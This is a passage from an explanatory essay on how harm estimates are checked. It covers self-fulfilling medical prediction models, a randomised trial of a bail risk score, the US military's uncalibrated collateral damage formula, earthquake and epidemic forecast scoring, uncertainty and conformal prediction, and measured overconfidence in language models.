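Estimating the last column is hard because we see only one of the two outcomes for each patient. A randomised trial solves this by assigning the treatment at random, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter patients' care just to collect better data. The alternative is to compare similar patients in the records who received different care. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and if some patients of each kind received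 each treatment. If every asthma patient went to hospital, the records contain no evidence about how asthma patients fare at home.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Once people act on a prediction, they may change whether it comes true. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the influence of predictions on their targets performativity. A flood warning can be self-negating, because people leave and the predicted deaths don't happen. A forecast of many arrests in one district can be self-fulfilling if the police send more patrols there, which then make more arrests.

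Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model. If they do this repeatedly, they may reach a stable point, where the model fits the data that its own use produces and retraining no longer changes it. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a model at a stable point can still be arbitrarily worse than the best available model. In one of its examples, retraining leads to the worst possible model.

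van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this could happen in medicine. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people near the end of life, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

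Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and until now all of them have received radiotherapy. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive for six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive with treatment, but only 30 would without it. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 70 and 50 per cent under the existing policy, and the hospital then decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 60 per cent. Deaths within six months rise from 80 to 100. All 20 extra deaths are in the fast-growing group, which no longer receives radiotherapy, while the slow-growing group still receives it and gets side effects but no benefit.

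Yet the model now ranks patients better, with its AUC up from 0.60 to 0.70, because the hospital has widened the gap between the groups.

A calibration check would detect the change, because the model predicts 50 per cent survival for the fast group and only 30 per cent survive. But if the hospital simply retrains the model, it will predict 30 per cent and be perfectly calibrated for that group. The fast group will still be below the threshold, so further retraining will not prevent the 20 additional deaths.

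A helpful tool can produce the opposite pattern. Suppose 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have heart attacks, and doctors use the tool to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25. The AUC also falls, from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged its tools by discrimination alone would keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw this one.

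Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a similar result about calibration. If a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not changed outcomes, because either it changed no one's treatment or it changed treatment only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, and a model's accuracy can also fall because the model is bad. But the harmful pattern appeared in the simulations even without extreme treatment effects. The researchers also say that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical software focuses on predictive performance.

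### Measuring the effect on harm

Finding out whether a tool reduces harm requires comparing what happens to people when decision-makers have it with what happens when they don't. Comparing the year before a tool was introduced with the year after is risky, because other policies may have changed too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the tool to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of patients treated by the other doctors or hospitals.

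A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized case by case whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which gives risk scores based on a defendant's age and criminal history, along with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. It counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone without cash bail who then missed court or committed a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it.

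Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but randomisation makes it possible to compare how often it occurs in the two groups. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants. Judges who see the score release 700 without cash bail, and 100 of them reoffend. Judges who do not see it release 720, and 110 reoffend. The score therefore prevents ten misses. But the judges who see it also release 600 people who do not reoffend, compared with 610 in the other group. Because defendants are assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would not reoffend if released. The judges with the score must therefore require cash bail from about ten more of these defendants, which leaves the total number of errors about the same.

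Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the real trial either. Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when they did not see it and 75 per cent when they did, but their error rate stayed the same. The recommendation alone was worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. In the cases where judges did not see it, it called for cash bail 36 per cent of the time and the judges required cash bail 25 per cent of the time, so part of the difference may come from a stricter threshold rather than from worse ranking of defendants by risk.

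The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing it in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. A judge who sees the score in half her cases may start to think about the other half in the same way, which would hide some of the score's effect. Randomising by judge avoids this but needs more judges. An error rate also doesn't measure harm, since some defendants pay cash bail and go free, while others lose their jobs because they can't pay. To measure harm, a trial would have to count the injuries and losses in both groups, including those the decisions caused.

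Such trials have to be large when the harm is rare. An evaluator would need more than 17,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in serious injuries of one fifth, from 2 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The trial would have to be larger still if it randomised whole offices or hospitals. Evaluators with fewer cases may have to count a more common event instead, and they then need evidence that reducing it also reduces injuries.

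## How simulations estimate harm and how far they have been checked

Unlike a machine-learning tool, a simulation can be built without any record of how past cases ended. An organisation can therefore rely on one for years without learning how often its estimates are right.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon has released, describes how American forces estimate collateral damage before a strike. Later versions have replaced this one, so some details may have changed. An analyst can follow the method with printed tables and a worksheet, but Defense Daily reported that by 2019 the armed forces required analysts to use a program called DCiDE.

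### Five questions and five levels

The method requires answers to five questions before any attack:

1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
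5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

An analyst works towards the answers in up to five levels. In each of the first four, the analyst looks up a distance in a reference table and draws a boundary that far from the target. If no house, school or other civilian object is inside the boundary, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, which uses more exact information.

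Level 1 uses one distance for every conventional weapon in the American inventory. Level 2 uses a distance for precision-guided weapons as a group, and level 3 uses one for the particular weapon. At level 4, the analyst also considers how sturdy the neighbouring buildings are, and the commander accepts restrictions on the attack. For example, the crew may have to set the fuse so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target building, where the ground or the building absorbs fragments. The restrictions shrink the danger zone but make it more likely that the mission will fail or friendly forces will be hurt.

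A "low" estimate still allows for some risk. At the first three levels, it means that a person standing in the open beyond the boundary has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At level 4, it means that a neighbouring building has less than a 1 per cent chance of structural damage from the blast, and the method assumes that civilians are indoors.

### The casualty formula

A strike that passes at one of the first four levels never gets a predicted number of casualties. The analyst estimates that number only at level 5, by applying a formula to each building or open space inside the danger zone:

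casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

To find the affected area, the analyst multiplies the building's length, width and number of floors, then multiplies the result by the share of the building inside the danger zone, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. The number of people per 1,000 square feet comes from a table that each regional command fills in for itself, with day, night and special-event figures for different kinds of building. The casualty factor is the proportion of people in the affected area whom the method assumes the strike will hurt. It is 0.25 if only the outer half of the danger zone reaches the building, and 1 otherwise.

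Suppose that 10,000 square feet of a building lie in that outer half, so the factor is 0.25, and that a warehouse holds 0.5 people per 1,000 square feet and a school holds 20. (Both densities are invented.) For a warehouse, the formula gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which the analyst rounds up to 2. For a school, it gives 10 × 20 × 0.25 = 50.

The bomb, the distance and the size of the building are the same for the school and the warehouse. An analyst who mistook the school for a warehouse would report an estimate 25 times too low, and a better model of the explosion would not correct the error. If the school were empty at night, the estimate for a night strike would be zero, and the analyst could approve the strike as "low" on condition that it took place then.

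The estimate also determines who can approve the strike. Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, describes two such rules in *Guest Post*, a summary of his research for the website Lawfare. In Iraq around 2005, a planned strike likely to cause 30 or more civilian casualties needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or someone higher. In Afghanistan around 2010, one expected civilian casualty was enough to require that approval. A commander in Iraq could therefore have approved the strike near the warehouse, while the same strike in Afghanistan would have needed approval from Washington. Former military practitioners writing in Just Security, a website on law and policy, report that American doctrine has since dropped the formal cutoff, but that who can approve a strike still depends on how many civilian casualties the operation's rules allow.

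### What the formula leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several things the method ignores. It does not count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers on a nearby road or people walking past. It assumes the weapon will work as designed. It also ignores secondary explosions, which occur when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel at the target.

These omissions all make the estimate too low, but other features make it too high. The densities reflect the most people normally expected in that kind of building, and analysts round the final total up. Nobody can tell from the formula alone which errors are larger. The answer may differ between a warehouse district at night and a crowded old town, where the estimate leaves out many more passers-by.

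The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count". They also tell commanders not to treat it as exact science, because the underlying data vary and intelligence may be wrong. The worksheet produces a single number, which leaves open how wide the range of error should be.

A more serious gap is that the formula cannot detect a misidentified target. The Joint Chiefs report, in a footnote to the first of the five questions, that misidentification causes most incidents of collateral damage. The formula counts people near the target, and people inside it if the building has both military and civilian uses, but it treats the occupants of an ordinary military target as the enemy. If an analyst mistakes a family for fighters, the family adds nothing to the estimate. The strike can then go ahead with a predicted civilian toll of zero, even if everyone involved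 followed the procedure.

### A disputed record

The best-known figures in the method's favour come from McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*. He found that civilians were harmed in fewer than 1 per cent of the pre-planned operations in which American forces had followed the process. Failure to identify the target caused 70 per cent of those incidents, and weapon malfunctions caused 22 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, a commander had knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate to the military advantage.

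If these figures are right, 10,000 such operations would produce fewer than 100 incidents, and the commander would have expected the casualties in only about 8% of them. The rest would come from causes that the formula does not include. A low rate of incidents is therefore weak evidence that the casualty estimates are accurate. To test the estimates, we would need to know how many casualties the analysts had predicted for these operations and how many occurred.

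McNeal's figures also leave out many of the most dangerous strikes, because they cover only pre-planned operations and troops under fire often call for air support at short notice. McNeal acknowledges that combat does not always allow forces to follow the full process. The figures also depend on someone noticing when civilians have been hurt.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested that last assumption in *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation for the *New York Times Magazine*. They surveyed the sites of 103 air strikes in three parts of northern Iraq that Islamic State had controlled, and found that one strike in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition's figures implied a rate of one in 157 for its strikes in Iraq, or about 0.6 per cent, which is close to McNeal's figure. The rate in the survey was 31 times higher. Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target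 near about half of the strikes that had killed civilians, which fits the Joint Chiefs' footnote about misidentification.

The survey and McNeal's study cover different wars and different kinds of strike. Khan and Gopal also worked in populated areas, where bombing is more likely to kill civilians than in open country, so the rate for the whole of Iraq was probably lower than one in five. But there is independent evidence that the military misses many casualties. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini et al., 2022), an assessment required by Congress, concluded that civilian harm is inherently hard to detect in air campaigns, particularly when strikes hit buildings. It cites a Joint Staff review that found that reports from outside the military accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017.

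The American strike on a building in West Mosul on 17 March 2017 was among the deadliest of the campaign. It targeted two Islamic State snipers on the second floor, who were firing at Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The guided bomb killed the snipers and more than 100 civilians. The Pentagon concluded that it had set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building.

Defense Daily reconstructed the decision from documents the military later released. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. Planners did not make even an informal damage estimate just before the strike, because the Iraqi troops were in immediate danger and earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the attack, did not know about the people in the building. The investigating officer, Brigadier General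 Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would have refused if he had known.

A more careful calculation might not have saved the victims. If the planners had entered what they believed about the building, the formula would have given a figure at or near zero for the people inside, and the method does not cover secondary explosions. But John Emery, a scholar who has written about the military's use of these estimates, told Defense Daily that the harm was foreseeable in urban warfare and that striking without a proper estimate was negligent.

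### The missing comparison with outcomes

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, thinks such surprises are a sign of a wider problem. In Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* in 2018, he and a co-author reported that nobody had ever calibrated the estimation process with real-world data. If the process were well calibrated, strikes estimated to cause two casualties would cause two on average. Lewis and his co-author thought the estimates might be too low, leading commanders to approve strikes they would otherwise refuse, or too high, leading them to give up strikes unnecessarily.

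Such a check needs a reliable count of the casualties. Suppose that analysts predict two casualties for each of 300 strikes, or 600 in total, and that the strikes actually cause 900. The estimates are a third too low. Suppose also that the military finds only 42 per cent of the casualties by itself, as the Joint Staff's review implies. It would count 378 and conclude that its estimates were much too high. If it then lowered them to match, commanders would approve more dangerous strikes. Lewis and his co-author warn of a similar vicious circle, in which low counts after strikes lead to low estimates for later ones.

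The selective labels problem arises here too, because strikes that commanders cancelled when the estimate was too high have no outcomes to check. Comparing estimates with outcomes would therefore test low estimates better than high ones.

Lewis had called for this comparison in a 2010 study for the Joint Staff. When Defense Daily asked him in early 2021 why it had not happened, he said that nobody in the Pentagon was championing such work and that it had no dedicated resources. He also could not say whether DCiDE had reduced civilian harm.

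The Pentagon tests the physical part of the simulation. In the 2025 financial year, engineers set off munitions underground and beneath a two-storey building to measure the debris, craters and blast, according to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E). They use the results to validate the models behind DCiDE, and DOT&E reported in 2022 that new data had reduced the margins of error in the distance tables. The engineers also collect video and mission reports from real strikes to check their predictions of weapons' effects on targets. These records would be a natural starting point for checking casualty estimates too, but DOT&E reports no comparison between predicted casualties and the number of civilians hurt.

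Such a comparison has probably become harder. The Pentagon planned a central repository of information about civilian harm, but work on it stalled in 2025 when the project to build its data platform ended, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). (The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The Civilian Protection Center's staff fell from about 40 to 9 in the same year. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) evaluated how well the military had carried out its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm, and The Intercept (2026) reports that, according to the inspector general, the military had stopped funding a database that tracks such harm.

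There is no public evidence that anyone has calibrated the casualty estimates since 2018. The military may have done so in secret, but it would have needed the kind of records it has stopped paying for.

The practitioners writing in Just Security defend the method. They say the estimates draw on empirical data, historical observations and lessons from earlier operations, and that when analysts have current intelligence about a building, they must use it instead of the standard density. They also quote Human Rights Watch, which called the method the military's best means of minimising civilian casualties.

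That is a good defence of the procedure as a whole. Much of the procedure's benefit probably comes from the first four levels, where planners look for a less harmful way to hit the target. To choose between two weapons, a commander only needs to know which will hurt fewer people, so the simulation can help as long as it ranks them correctly. But a commander who has to decide whether 50 casualties would be excessive needs the number itself to be about right. The defence is weaker here, because checking the numbers would mean comparing all the estimates with what happened, not just learning lessons from particular strikes.

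### Where machine learning could help

Most of the known weaknesses concern where people are and who they are, which is the kind of information that machine learning can extract from images. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on CNA's analysis of several thousand real incidents and suggested four places to start:

- **Passers-by.** A program could watch the area around a target and raise an alert when more people appear, because operators who are concentrating on the target may not notice them.
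- **Changes since the estimate.** A program could compare the images behind the estimate with newer ones. Extra vehicles outside a building, for example, might mean that there are more people inside.
- **Mistaken tracking.** A program could warn operators who have lost the car they were following and are now watching a different one.
- **Protected symbols.** A program could recognise a red cross or red crescent that everyone had missed.

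These proposals address problems that the formula cannot. The alert for passers-by covers people whom the formula excludes, and the tracking alert might prevent some of the misidentifications that cause most incidents. None depends on a record of past casualties, since developers can train the programs on some labelled images and test them on others. But a program that spots vehicles well in clear daylight images may do worse through dust or cloud, and the people in the Mosul building would have been invisible from above. Lewis and Ilachinski do not expect AI to eliminate civilian harm, and they doubt whether armed forces will choose to build these tools.

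Machine learning could also improve the formula. A program could use wide-area surveillance to measure how many people use a certain kind of building at each hour, and replace the standard density with that measurement. A program could also be trained on past strikes to predict casualties directly, but it would need accurate counts. If it were trained on the military's own counts, it would predict the casualties that the military notices, much as the hospital program described earlier predicted the cost of care rather than illness.

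Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes an existing tool of this kind from Palantir, which also works on the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. The program searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a user-chosen distance of a proposed target. It always checks the official list of sites that forces must not attack, but that list can be out of date, so Palantir suggests adding sources such as phone locations and recent photographs. The user chooses which sources to add, and the program will miss a school that appears in none of the sources it checks.

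David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who helped run the air war in Afghanistan, told the magazine that he welcomed such tools but did not think they would be useful in a war with China, where there might be tens of thousands of targets a day. A Pentagon official quoted in the same article thought greater speed would put civilians at much higher risk, and that even a small reduction in harm would be worth pursuing.

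Speed is also easier to measure than accuracy. The Department of War says an AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in one Army exercise, but it gives no figure for how often the validated information was correct.

### Simulations with a score

Earthquakes and epidemics also kill people in places where the dead are hard to count, yet forecasters in both fields publish their estimates and compare them with the recorded deaths.

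The US Geological Survey runs a system called PAGER, which estimates the death toll of a large earthquake, usually within half an hour. It maps how strongly the ground shook, counts the people exposed to each level of shaking, multiplies each count by the death rate for that level and adds up the results. Suppose a million people feel strong shaking, which kills one in 100,000, and 50,000 feel violent shaking, which kills one in 100. The estimate would be 10 + 500 = 510 deaths.

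This is almost the same calculation as the casualty formula, with a death rate in place of the casualty factor, but PAGER's death rates come from past disasters. In *An Empirical Model for Global Earthquake Fatality Estimation* (2010), Kishor Jaiswal and David Wald chose the rates for each country or region that best reproduced the deaths recorded in earthquakes between 1973 and 2007. The rates are therefore higher in countries where buildings collapse more easily, even though nobody modelled individual buildings.

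Even so, PAGER can be wrong by a large factor. After the earthquake in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, its first estimates put the most likely toll between 1,000 and 10,000. The range rose to between 10,000 and 100,000 as seismologists learned more about the rupture, and more than 50,000 people died. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, PAGER indicated that the toll would probably exceed 10,000. Published counts have stayed below 6,000, though they may be too low because the country was in a civil war. PAGER also estimates only deaths from shaking, whereas most of the people who died in Japan's 2011 earthquake drowned in the tsunami.

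These errors are large, but anyone can see them, and the Survey can use them to adjust the death rates. Emergency services can also use them to judge roughly how far to trust the next alert.

Researchers tested epidemic forecasts more systematically. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups. Some groups used statistical models that extended recent trends. Others used simulations that divide a population into people who can catch the disease, are infectious or have recovered, and calculate how many move between these categories. All the groups had to submit their forecasts before the outcome was known.

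In *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (2022), Estee Cramer and colleagues compared the death forecasts of 27 models with those of a simple baseline, which assumed that the coming weeks would be like the most recent one. About two-thirds of the models beat the baseline. A forecast that combined the predictions of many groups was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead.

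The other third of the models did no better than the baseline, although experts had built them and some were very elaborate. A health department that relied on one of them could not have discovered this without the scores, and commanders who use collateral damage estimates have no such scores. A comparable baseline would predict, for every strike near an occupied building, the average number of casualties from earlier strikes of that kind. Nobody has published evidence that the formula predicts casualties better than that average.

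## Uncertainty and overconfident estimates

The third premise is that the uncertainty reported with a harm estimate is correct, even if the estimate is imprecise. "Between 2 and 27 deaths" is a vague forecast, but its uncertainty is reported correctly if the true figure falls inside such ranges as often as the stated confidence level implies. "Eight deaths" sounds better but may be misleading. An estimate is overconfident when its stated certainty exceeds its actual accuracy. Overconfidence in a harm estimate is dangerous because it removes the user's reason to look further in the cases where looking further would help.

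### Chance and ignorance

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) review the distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world, like the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data could reduce. A doctor who knows that exactly 10 per cent of patients like hers die within a month still cannot tell whether this one will, because of aleatoric uncertainty. If she had seen only five such patients, she would also have epistemic uncertainty, since she wouldn't know whether the rate was 10 per cent or 30. The distinction matters in practice because epistemic uncertainty can be a reason to wait and gather more data, which would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

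The distinction between chance and missing knowledge can depend on what information is available. Suppose that families shelter in a warehouse on one night in five, with no known pattern. A planner who has only the record of past nights has to treat their presence tonight as chance, and a thousand more nights of records would leave the probability at 20 per cent. A colleague with a camera on the door can check whether they are there. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about a coin, whose fall would be more predictable to someone who knew its exact physical state, and concludes that the distinction is clear only within a particular model.

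When developers call some uncertainty irreducible, they mean irreducible given the facts that their tool records. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) points out that recording another fact reduces the uncertainty due to chance but increases the uncertainty due to ignorance.

Some ignorance does not fit the usual definition. If every asthma patient in the pneumonia records had gone to hospital, another million records of the same kind would reveal nothing about how such patients fare at home. This uncertainty isn't due to chance, because records from a hospital that sent some asthma patients home would start to reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that such cases exist, using a toy example in which no amount of data from the usual source helps but one observation from elsewhere removes all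 doubt. Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can reduce from ignorance that only data from a different source can reduce.

### How errors multiply

Many harm estimates, like those from the military's casualty formula, are products of several uncertain numbers. Suppose an analyst expects 80 people in a building, 40 per cent of them in the part the blast will reach, and a quarter of those to die. The estimate is 80 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 8 deaths. Suppose also that the three errors are independent and that the analyst knows each number to within a factor of two at 95 per cent confidence, so the building probably holds between 40 and 160 people.

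If all three numbers were too low by a factor of two, the true figure would be 64, but independent errors seldom line up like that. To combine them, take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Independent errors then add as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3 × (ln 2)²) ≈ 1.20, and *e*^1.20 ≈ 3.3.

The combined estimate is therefore accurate to within a factor of about 3.3, which gives a range of about 2 to 27 deaths, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. If the errors shared a cause, such as an out-of-date photograph, they would tend to go in the same direction, and the range would widen towards 1 to 64.

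Better intelligence about one of the numbers helps less than one might hope. Counting the people in the building exactly would narrow the range only to about 3 to 21. And this is just the ignorance. Even if all three numbers were exactly right, 32 people would each have a one in four chance of dying, and the toll could easily be anything from 3 to 13. (It would vary more if one collapsing roof decided the fate of everyone under it.)

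Now suppose the commander sees only "8" for this strike, and can choose another with an estimate of 9 and a range of 8 to 10. The second strike is the better choice despite its higher estimate, even for a commander who cares only about the average. The first estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high, so the first strike's average toll is about 9.7. If strikes with more than 10 expected deaths must go to a more senior officer, the first strike won't be sent, although there is more than a one in three chance that its true expected toll is above 10. If the analyst reports "low" for everything under 10, the commander can't even tell the first strike from one that would probably kill nobody.

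### Recalibration, ensembles and conformal prediction

A tool can express uncertainty most simply as a probability. If the probabilities are wrong, developers can often recalibrate them without rebuilding the tool. They take cases they did not use for training, compare the stated probabilities with what happened, and fit a correction. If 24 per cent of the families given an 8 per cent risk of harm came to harm, the corrected tool shows a risk of 24 per cent for such families.

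One common correction for neural networks is temperature scaling. The network produces a raw score *z*, and the developer divides it by a constant *T*, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*/*T*)).

A score of 3 becomes 95 per cent with *T* = 1 and 82 per cent with *T* = 2. The developer picks the *T* that best fits the held-out cases. Since every case gets the same *T*, the ranking does not change, and the method cannot fix a tool whose estimates are overconfident for some families and underconfident for others.

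Even a well-calibrated probability combines uncertainty from chance with uncertainty from ignorance. An estimate of 50 per cent may rest on 10,000 similar cases, half of which ended in harm, or on hardly any evidence. To try to separate chance from ignorance, a developer can train an ensemble of several models, for instance on different random samples of the records, and compare their predictions. If they all give 50 per cent, the uncertainty is probably due to chance. If half give 10 per cent and half give 90, the average is the same, but the uncertainty evidently comes from ignorance.

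*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that this separation is never exact, because measures meant for one kind of uncertainty detect the other about as well. A worse problem with ensembles is that models trained on the same records can share the same gaps. Ten models trained on the pneumonia records could all wrongly rate asthma patients as low-risk. Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble can shrink to zero while real ignorance remains, so a user should treat disagreement as a warning but agreement as only weak reassurance.

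Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it in the 1990s, and *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that it adds a measure of uncertainty to an existing model instead of solving the prediction problem afresh. Suppose that an armed force had reliable casualty counts for 99 past strikes that nobody had used in building its formula. The simplest version of the method would then work like this:

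1. Choose how often the range should contain the true number, say 90 per cent.
2. For each of the 99 strikes, calculate the gap between the predicted and the actual number of casualties.
3. Sort the gaps from smallest to largest.
4. Take the gap in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, rounding the position up if it is not a whole number. Suppose this gap is 6.
5. For a new strike, report the prediction plus or minus 6. A prediction of 8 becomes a range of 2 to 14.

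Let *n* be the number of past cases, *Y* the outcome of the new case, *C* the range reported for it and α the permitted rate of misses, here 10 per cent. The guarantee is

P(*Y* is in *C*) ≥ 1 − α.

*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains why it holds. When the new strike's gap is ranked by size among the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it is among the 90 smallest. The argument does not depend on how the formula works or whether it is any good, but a bad formula has large gaps and therefore gets wide ranges.

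Conformal prediction's guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Nothing about a new strike can identify it as the new one. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that this is a weaker requirement than the common assumption that cases are independent and come from the same distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the next. A first strike on a city unlike any in the records is not exchangeable with the earlier strikes, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

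Even where it applies, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 strikes are in open country and 100 are in crowded towns. If the ranges contain the true number for 95 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second, they are right 855 + 45 = 900 times, or 90 per cent overall. A commander planning a strike in a town would then see a range labelled "90 per cent" when such ranges are wrong 55 per cent of the time. This can easily happen when the method uses the same gap for every case, because the gap will be larger than necessary for easy cases and much too small for hard ones.

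One remedy is to run the procedure separately for each group, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls Mondrian conformal prediction. This requires knowing in advance which groups matter and having enough cases in each. With fewer than nine past strikes in towns, the position in step 4 lies beyond the end of the list, and the method can't give a finite 90 per cent range. In general, no version of the method can guarantee exact coverage for every individual case.

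The average is even less informative when harm is rare. For a yes-or-no outcome, the method reports a set of possible answers, which may be "harm", "no harm" or both. If no more than 10 per cent of cases end in harm, a tool that always reported "no harm" would meet the 90 per cent guarantee while missing every harm. To avoid this, a developer has to require the guarantee to hold separately for the cases that end in harm.

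### How sure language models are

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that recent networks were worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, and that temperature scaling was a surprisingly effective correction. Users can now ask a language model how sure it is, but the number it gives may not match how often it is right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also well known in people.

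One of the six sets resembles a harm estimate. The models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The true probability was calculated from American life tables. For guesses within one year, the models were 34 per cent confident on average, but the true probability was below 10 per cent. For guesses within 20 years, they were 81 per cent confident on average, and the true probability was 92 per cent. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were close to calibrated overall, with confidence and true probability both at 54 per cent. The other six were 67 per cent confident, while the true probability was 53 per cent.

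Medical results show the same improvement in newer models, except when the correct answer is missing from the options. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-4o, released in 2024, stated 91 per cent confidence and got 78 per cent right. GPT-5, from 2025, stated 81 per cent and got 83 per cent right. The researchers then replaced the correct answer to every question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose this option only 19 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4o did. Its average confidence fell to 69 per cent, which was still far too high given that about four in five of its answers were wrong.

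Calibration also depends on the subject. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, used 2,000 questions from the same collection of exams, covering 20 specialties. Across six models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for skin conditions and 14 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would not see how much the gap varies between specialties.

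The probabilities a language model calculates for each word or fragment it might produce next may be a better guide to its uncertainty than the confidence it states when asked. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that these probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence on American medical exam questions, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. Companies don't always give users access to these probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

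A child welfare office needs something closer to a forecast than to an exam answer that somebody already knows, and models have a mixed record on forecasts. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five leading models 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. When the models were more than 90 per cent confident, they were wrong between 15 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

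*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on questions from another such market, which they had to answer from memory. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while predicting the base rate for every question would have scored about 0.216.

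Systems built for forecasting do much better. They search for news, combine several forecasts and often recalibrate the result, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes. ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, although the human forecasts date from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems in another tournament that summer, but by a margin too small to rule out luck.

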